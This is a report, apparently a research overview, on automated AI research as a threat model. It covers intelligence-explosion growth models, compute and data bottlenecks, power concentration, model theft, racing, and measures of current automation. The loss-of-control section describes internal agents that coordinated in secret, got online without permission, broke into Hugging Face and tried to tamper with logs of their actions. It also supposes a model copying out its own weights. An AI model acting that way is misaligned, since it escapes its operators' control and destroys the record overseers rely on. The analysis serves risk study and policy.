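# Automated AI research as a threat model: concentrated power, stolen models and racing

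## What the threat model says and where it came from

In automated AI research, AI systems come up with ideas, write code, run experiments, and train and evaluate new models. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, already give much of this work to their own systems and plan to give them more. The fear is that as AI takes over the research, progress will speed up inside a few companies, which will gain abilities that nobody outside can match or check. Their models would then become worth stealing. Rivals would see this coming, hurry, and accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

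A chain of this sort is called a threat model, a term from computer security. It describes how events could lead from a capability or an actor to a harm, so that people can decide what to guard against. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, includes a threat model for each ability it tracks and uses it to set a measurable threshold. An ability qualifies for tracking only if the company can measure it and identify a plausible causal pathway from it to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new and either immediate or irreparable. The company doesn't have to estimate how likely the harm is. A threat model is therefore weaker than a forecast, and a company can reasonably keep one for an outcome it never expects to happen.

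### What AI research consists of

Most of the work is unglamorous. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published soon after GPT-5 launched in 2025, describes researchers adjusting a model's training settings, running thousands of tests, comparing the outputs and looking for ways to get more out of the same hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in June 2026, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). An engineer may spend a day finding out why a routine upgrade has begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs.

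Dean Ball argues in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in his policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, that much of AI research reduces to software engineering, which would make it unusually exposed to automation. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly think AI research and development (R&D) may well be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies doing it have unmatched data on their own working methods.

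One objection is that choosing what to work on is the hard part of research, and Favaro and Clark concede that Claude is still much worse at this than people. They answer that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. This is a good argument that AI can take over most of the labour, but it does not show that AI could do without human direction. Favaro and Clark say it is unclear whether current training methods could ever produce the judgment Claude lacks.

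Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers inside a model until its outputs become useful. These learned numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a very large file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Copying the file is a much smaller job than training the model, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more.

Compute is the hardware and processing time used to train models, run experiments and run finished models. A developer with a lot of compute can run many copies of its best model at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that once models do AI research at expert level, a single frontier developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if the models cost about as much to run as today's. Such companies now employ thousands. Anyone who stole the weights of such a model would also gain this workforce,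 provided they had the compute to run it.

Internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, tends to come before public release because the developer can use a model while still refining it for launch. Developers also have a research incentive to deploy internally, since an improved model can immediately help build the next one. Anthropic's chart of how much code its staff produce marks the date employees got access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release date.

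Researchers disagree about how far internal systems are ahead of released ones. Most of those whom Transformer interviewed in 2025 thought the gap was a single release. Companies depend on investors believing they have a technical edge, so hiding their best model is expensive. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI training-data startup Mechanize, said, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thought the incentive could reverse once internal systems drove most of the progress. Erdil's argument seems sound for a company that makes money from its best model as a product, but weaker if the model is worth more as a researcher. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could then happen without anyone outside the company being able to see it.

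A model can also cause harm before it is released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for tightening safeguards at every stage of training. One was evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. The other was an attack that the company's own agents carried out during an internal test.

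### From Turing to the company policies

In a 1951 talk called *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing imagined machines that learn from experience and expected them to overtake people. The statistician I. J. Good described more clearly how clever machines could lead to cleverer successors. In a paper often dated to 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

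Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Retellings tend to omit this condition. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his career warning about the problem of controlling such machines, ends his quotation of the passage just before the condition in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

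Good's argument that each machine could build a better one leaves open how much better and how soon. If every generation gained less than the one before, the intelligence explosion would stall. Yudkowsky reframed this as a question about growth rates (how much more intelligence a system gains by using a given amount of intelligence to improve itself) and called it an open problem. The modern version of the argument also requires less than Good's. His machine had to outperform everyone at everything, whereas the version from Chan and colleagues requires only systems that match experts at AI research and are cheap enough to run in large numbers.

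Developers began to write the idea into their policies in 2023. That December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) warned that a model able to do AI research fully autonomously "could set off an intelligence explosion", which it defined as a runaway process in which a system's improvements make it better at improving itself. The company feared that this could happen too fast for it to anticipate and react. Anthropic had proposed its own policy in September 2023. The version that took effect in October 2024 lists autonomous R&D among the abilities that call for stronger safeguards, according to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI rules. The test in Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* is, roughly, whether AI could compress two years of past progress into one.

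OpenAI's first framework put autonomous research in the same category, "model autonomy", as a model's ability to survive and copy itself outside the company. In April 2025 OpenAI separated the two and gave self-improvement its own category, reasoning that a rapid acceleration that both insiders and outsiders find hard to track is a distinct and perhaps irreversible danger. The company was still concerned with people losing control of the technology, and none of the ability categories in the 2025 framework is about who gains power over whom. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

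Three publications in 2025 made power and secrecy prominent in the discussion. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and two co-authors, dealt with small groups using AI to seize power. Chan and colleagues cite *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for the danger that a state might strike, or threaten to, before a rival's AI lead becomes decisive. *AI 2027* is a fictional account of an intelligence explosion in the near future, and Transformer noted that one of its key premises is that the public may not get to see the most powerful models. These works added the worry that an AI's makers, or whoever commands them, might keep firm control of it to the older worry that it would escape them.

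A September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues combines these concerns. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. People from competing companies rarely sign a joint warning about what their employers are building, though their signatures are stronger evidence of their concern than of the threat itself. Some of them work for firms that gain when investors believe their systems are about to improve themselves, which raises the suspicion that the warning is partly marketing. Anthropic's post in June met the same suspicion. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found in the post "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". However, the September paper also asks governments to consider making companies report on their internal use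 of AI and admit outside auditors, which is evidence against a purely commercial motive.

### Four risks, and loss of control

An abrupt speed-up is dangerous mainly because other things don't speed up with it. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI might help people design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine.

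Concentrated power is a separate concern. Companies, states and branches of government restrain one another only while none of them can think and act far more effectively than the rest. A developer or government with a long enough lead in AI might gain that advantage, possibly with systems that nobody else knows it has.

Chan and colleagues say little about theft beyond suggesting that some systems should run on isolated networks, partly so that their weights cannot leak. Developers and governments have given theft more attention. Once a model is as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a capable mid-career assistant, OpenAI prescribes tighter security, its only safeguard under the heading of self-improvement at that level. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why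 Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order concerned access rather than theft, but it treated a commercial model as something close to a controlled good.

Racing means that rivals accept more risk than each would choose alone, because they fear falling behind. Anthropic, itself one of the competitors, would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, a wish that Scientific American reported near the top of its coverage. But it argues that one laboratory stopping alone would change little except who leads, and that anyone who secretly continued during a joint pause could take the lead. This argument suits a company that wants to continue, though a company caught in a race would also be expected to believe it. Anthropic says it expects it would slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

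Loss of control is a different harm from all of these. It means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. Asking whose orders the system is following usually distinguishes it from the other harms. An AI that helps a general take over a capital may do exactly what he orders, and a stolen model may follow the thief's instructions as well as it followed its maker's. A model that copies its own weights out of the company without a human ordering it to is a case of loss of control, even though it looks like theft from the outside.

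The attack mentioned above is an early example of the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) to work on hacking tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. OpenAI did contain them, so the failure of control was temporary.

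Automated research could make such failures worse. People who no longer do the work lose the chance and the skill to notice what has gone wrong. A misaligned system, whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could also pass its faults on to the successors it builds. All four risks can add to the danger, for example when a race shortens testing or when a thief runs a model without its maker's safeguards. The four would still be risks if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted.

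### Two probabilities

The probability that AI research will become largely automated should be estimated separately from the probability that this will end in catastrophe. Chan and colleagues write that AI systems are "on track" to automate most AI research within a few years, but they almost always use "could" when they describe the consequences. They also list reasons why automation might not lead to catastrophe. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general. Physical experiments, supply chains and regulation might slow progress outside the laboratory. AI might also speed up safety research, and rivals might catch up soon enough to preserve the checks on power.

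Catastrophe by this route can be unlikely even when automated AI research is very likely. Let *a* be the probability that AI research becomes largely automated, *b* the probability that automation, if it happens, sets off an intelligence explosion, and *c* the probability that such an explosion ends in catastrophe. The probability that all three happen is *a* × *b* × *c*. With invented values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, that is 0.032, or about 3 percent.

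The product *a* × *b* × *c* covers only catastrophes that follow an explosion, but automated research could also lead to catastrophe without one. In the future that Anthropic considers most likely on present evidence, people still set the direction of research, but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. That would be enough to run mass surveillance or tailored manipulation on a scale no human team could manage. If *d* is the probability of catastrophe when research is automated and no explosion follows, the full expression is *a* × (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *d*). Setting *d* at 0.01 raises the total in the example from 3.2 to about 3.7 percent.

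People who disagree about the threat model are often disagreeing about different parts of it. In 2025, Erdil doubted *a* and *b*. He thought that full automation was far off and that automating the research effort would not by itself drive enormous progress. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. That is evidence about *a*, with some bearing on *b* and almost none on *c* or *d*.

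## How automated research could speed up AI progress

The probability that automated research would set off an intelligence explosion, *b* above, depends on a feedback loop. An AI system that can do research adds to its developer's research workforce. The bigger workforce finds better ways to build and run AI, and the resulting systems add still more to the workforce. Progress might speed up enormously or hardly at all, depending on how much each cycle adds and how long it takes.

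Chan and colleagues focus on improvements in software, which they define as algorithms, data, code and the way a company organises its research. A developer can use better software for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. They therefore ask whether progress could accelerate sharply even if a company's stock of chips hardly grew.

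Engineers have long used fast chips to design faster ones, but people have still done much of the work at human speed. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automated researchers can work around the clock.

### How large the automated workforce could be

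The claim that one developer could run millions of AI researchers rests on a single division. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. For the amount of text in a day's research, they turn to a benchmark of AI research tasks by Wijk and colleagues, on which models wrote 5 × 10^5 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing one by the other gives

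10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers. A day's research might take ten times more or fewer tokens than this, so they give a range from 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes running costs similar to today's, so it would be lower if expert-level systems had to reason at much greater length. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity as research labour, leaving none for paying customers. The benchmark figure measures how much the models wrote in a working day, which may differ from a day's worth of expert research. Still, if such corrections reduced the central estimate by 90%, a developer would have 2 million researchers.

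This workforce would also grow without new chips. Chan and colleagues expect it to grow a hundredfold over months or years if efficiency keeps improving at its present pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The forecast is based on evidence that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, although cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall.

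### A model of the loop

More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress, so the size of the workforce cannot settle the matter. Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed to describe innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice the labour brings twice the improvement, and below 1 it brings less, for instance because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder discoveries become as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

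(1/A) × dA/dt = A^(−β) × E^λ

If β is positive, every rise in *A* lowers the growth rate, and only more labour can offset this. As long as people do the research, a company has to hire that labour. After full automation, the software itself supplies the labour, and the model assumes that *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant.

There are two ways to justify this step. Suppose first that better software makes AI cheaper to run. Twice the efficiency then means twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Suppose instead that better software makes AI more capable. The company then gets better researchers rather than more of them, and one has to assume that the gain is worth a proportional increase in their number. Chan and colleagues call this second assumption potentially questionable. Either way, the equation becomes

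(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), with c = k^λ

The growth rate now rises with *A* when λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a steady rate if *r* equals 1, and slows if *r* is below 1. Since computing has physical limits, *r* must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would come before then.

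In a worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI research. Because λ − β = 0.39, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency.

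| Doubling of software quality | Length in months | Months since the start | Pace afterwards, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.2 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11 times |

Progress would be more than ten times faster than today after about 17 months. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

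If the doubling times kept shrinking at this rate forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.76) months, or just under 19 months, and software quality would become infinite, which is impossible. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field takes such results literally. He thinks this type of equation can still be useful if it fits a long period of growth before it fails. The 17-month figure depends on the equation holding for nine doublings, which would make software about 500 times better than at the start.

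### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality has grown at a steady rate, the equation implies that this ratio equals λ/β. For example, if quality grew by 30 percent a year while effort grew by 20 percent, *r* would be about 1.5. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to infer from history whether the loop would explode. Forethought's earlier analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown.

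Ho and Whitfill's estimates favour acceleration but are far from establishing it. Their central estimates of *r* for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1 for explosive progress. But the 90 percent intervals, as reported by Chan and colleagues, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which progress would slow down. With *r* at 0.73 and β unchanged, each doubling would take about 21 percent longer than the one before.

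The timing is even less certain, because it depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers immediately more than doubles their output, while the version of the equation that Ord describes does not allow λ above 1. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, progress would reach the tenfold pace after about 23 months instead of 17.

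### Diminishing returns to AI labour

Any historical estimate of *r* already reflects that ideas get harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. But historical data cannot show whether AI labour would run into diminishing returns sooner than human labour does.

There is some evidence that today's AI agents find the easy improvements and then stall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. An agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors achieve a further 1 percent speed-up for roughly every $2,500 of labour. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply than that, but its results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham,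 who worked on the test, compares such agents to apple-pickers who quickly strip the low branches. If millions of automated researchers all stalled at the same point, they would be worth much less than millions of people. However, this result comes from a single run on one narrow task, and a better model might get further.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which need chips. If a company had a thousand times more researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments. How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce compute, for example through a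 better choice of experiments. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute limits research effort, no matter how much labour the company adds. An intelligence explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

One study estimated σ, a measure of how easily companies can replace labour with compute, from the behaviour of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more compute per employee, as we would expect if compute can easily replace labour. The study estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that compute need not hold back an intelligence explosion.

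Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this model, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers do not speed up research unless the number of experiments grows with them.

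So the same data lead to opposite answers, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much compute went to research, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90 percent of its R&D compute that year for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a changing ratio could make their second result badly wrong. Their first result is also uncertain, because σ dropped to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

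The main question in this dispute is whether small experiments can predict what will work in huge models. They sometimes can, since developers already forecast the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. More efficient algorithms would not remove the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier models in the same proportion. A company could find out more by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

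### Data

Models also need material to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them.

In mathematics and coding, developers have partly overcome this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works because a computer can check the answers quickly. The same method suits AI research, since an agent can change a training program and soon see whether it runs faster. In biology, by contrast, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

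A shortage of data might therefore limit the feedback loop to some capabilities without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI remained mediocre at work that is hard to check. Ord likewise doubts that today's methods would succeed, even with unlimited compute, at tasks whose results nobody can rate cleanly. A narrow acceleration could still do harm, since hacking may well be among the abilities that improve fastest. But a system built to win benchmarks might discover a much better way of learning, and the gains would then spread to broader capabilities. Public evidence is not enough to judge how likely that is, and developers publish almost nothing about what they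 spend on data.

### Tasks that resist automation

A necessary step that still depends on people limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become. The same is true of the algorithms that AI tries to improve. Suppose two algorithms each account for half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that half to zero, training would still need half the original compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls because AI cannot improve the remaining part. They expect larger gains in work such as making models more efficient to run, where checking a result takes few resources, than in designing new architectures, where it takes many. Very large training runs are another possible bottleneck. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that engineers monitor these runs with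 rules of thumb and intervene on the fly, and that there is little data on how well AI can help.

The argument that such bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth is theoretical. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that feed one another, and an economy that spends part of its growing output on further research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI took over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not overturn this result as long as the automation of tasks advanced fast enough.

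The simulation shows what would happen if automation stayed ahead of the bottlenecks, but not whether it will. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and his co-author Anton Korinek, concede that nobody has empirical data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will slow progress. The six-year figure also depends on hardware research and economic growth, so it is not an estimate for a company that improves only its software.

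### Long training runs

Even a flawless automated researcher has to wait months for a new model to train. Ord calls the time needed for one full cycle of AI improving AI the generation time. Most models of this process leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous. Ord shows that the generation time determines whether growth could, even in theory, become infinite by a particular date.

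If the generation time never falls below some minimum, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, because only finitely many generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Ord illustrates what it would take with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose that automated researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. More generally, generation times must shrink fast enough that the sum of infinitely many of them is finite. The gain from each generation matters much less, and can even be the same every time.

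In practice, the generation time will eventually stop falling. An AI system can rewrite a model's scaffold, the software around it, in seconds, but designing a better way to train the model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. He finds it plausible that growth will accelerate while machines replace people in the loop, settle into a very fast but steady exponential once the generation time stops falling, and finally level off.

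The worked example above conflicts with this limit. Its ninth doubling takes about two weeks, roughly a sixth of the length of a three-month training run. Training runs would have to become much shorter, or most of the improvement would have to come without new ones. Both are conceivable, since more efficient training would let a system reach a given level of ability sooner, and developers can repeatedly improve an existing model through post-training, the further training that follows the main run. But Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much either approach can achieve.

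The limit does not make the loop safe. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

### Why the loop does not yet sustain itself

The worked example begins at full automation, which no company has reached. Cunningham and colleagues examine the present, when AI works alongside people, and ask whether AI can already keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. A software-driven explosion would require it.

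One test of whether automated research would keep accelerating AI progress multiplies three quantities. The first is the return to research, which is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. The second is how much research effort a more capable AI adds. The third is the gain in capability that better algorithms bring. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and the acceleration sustains itself.

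They set the first quantity at about 1, because both the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks, rise with training compute. There is almost no direct evidence on the second, so they calculate that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more point on the index would have to increase research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

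The observed productivity gain seems to be lower than 15 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

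Even 9 percent a point is probably too high, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. The survey also concerned Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would be only 2 to 4 percent a point over the same 16 points.

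But the 15 percent threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, yet one of the estimates they list is tenfold. If research effort still triples, a tenfold rate would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and a true gain of 9 percent would exceed it. "Not yet" looks like the best reading of the evidence, but the margin is smaller than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests.

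The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which models became much more useful to researchers, so the latest figure may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also mention obstacles left out of the calculation, such as local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

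### Why estimates of *r* may be too high or too low

The most serious reason to think estimates of *r* are too high is that software and compute have grown together. Researchers usually measure software progress as the improvement that growth in compute does not explain, but some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. The Transformer, for example, brings fairly small gains in small ones. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that the efficiency of pretraining, the main training run, improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If a company's compute stopped growing, part of the progress usually attributed to software might stop too.

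However, researchers may have developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected more compute every year. If the stock of chips were fixed, people or AI systems would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, and they might find them.

Other considerations suggest that estimates of *r* are too low. Most cover only pretraining and ignore gains from post-training and from better tools around the model. They also count a more capable researcher as some number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius. Chan and colleagues point out that, if so, gains in capability would add more to the workforce than the model assumes.

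Some errors could make estimates of *r* either too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field. If they defined a field too narrowly, they missed outsiders who contributed to its progress, and if those outsiders grew in number at a different rate, the estimate is wrong. The existing estimates also use training efficiency, whereas the number of automated researchers depends more directly on the efficiency of running models. Nobody knows whether research effort brings similar returns in both.

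Economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion. With enormous amounts of labour, other limits may appear, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another. Even an exact measurement of today's returns would not settle whether growth runs to infinity, because Ord shows that this depends on returns along the whole path.

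## How much AI research is automated today

Whether AI can keep accelerating its own progress depends partly on how much of the research it already does. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the systems themselves. Anthropic published a large set of figures in June 2026, days after filing to go public, and Tom's Hardware noted that timing and that all the figures were self-reported and unaudited. The only close outside examination since then was by METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

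The available figures measure either the share of the work that AI does, the extra output of researchers who use it, or the pace at which models improve. AI could write all of a company's code while making its researchers only somewhat faster, because much of their work isn't coding.

### Shares of the work

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines merged into the company's production codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The true share may be higher, since Anthropic fails to trace some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes files that other software generated. But this measure gives a line in a routine fix the same weight as a line of code for an important experiment.

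In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic classes this work as AL4, in which Claude takes the lead but humans still supervise.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The models may be generous to work like their own, and if a newer model did the later ratings, part of the rise could come from the change of model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. The index is new and nobody outside the company can reproduce it, so it is weak support for such a strong forecast.

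OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration*, also published in September 2026, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction, but a researcher who has to step in during a half-day task can hardly leave the system alone for several days.

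### Tests of research ability

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure should not be read as a speed-up of real training runs, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Mythos Preview still far outperforms the person, at least on a task with a fixed goal that is scored by speed.

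Another of its experiments left more to the agents. They had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

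Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model from November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 percent. The human choices were easy to beat because the researcher had gone wrong in every case. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The models are getting better at suggesting next steps, but the test gives no reason to think that they choose better than researchers overall.

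*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an outside experiment with less favorable results. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their question. Still, the result fits Anthropic's view that Claude executes research much better than it directs it.

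METR's time horizon was long the standard outside measure of how much work an AI system can do alone. It measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The figure was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and "at least" 16 hours for Mythos Preview. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which cut recent models' scores by up to 20 percent. It also cautions that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon therefore cannot show whether progress sped up further after the spring of 2026. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with a steep acceleration, at least at OpenAI.

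### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

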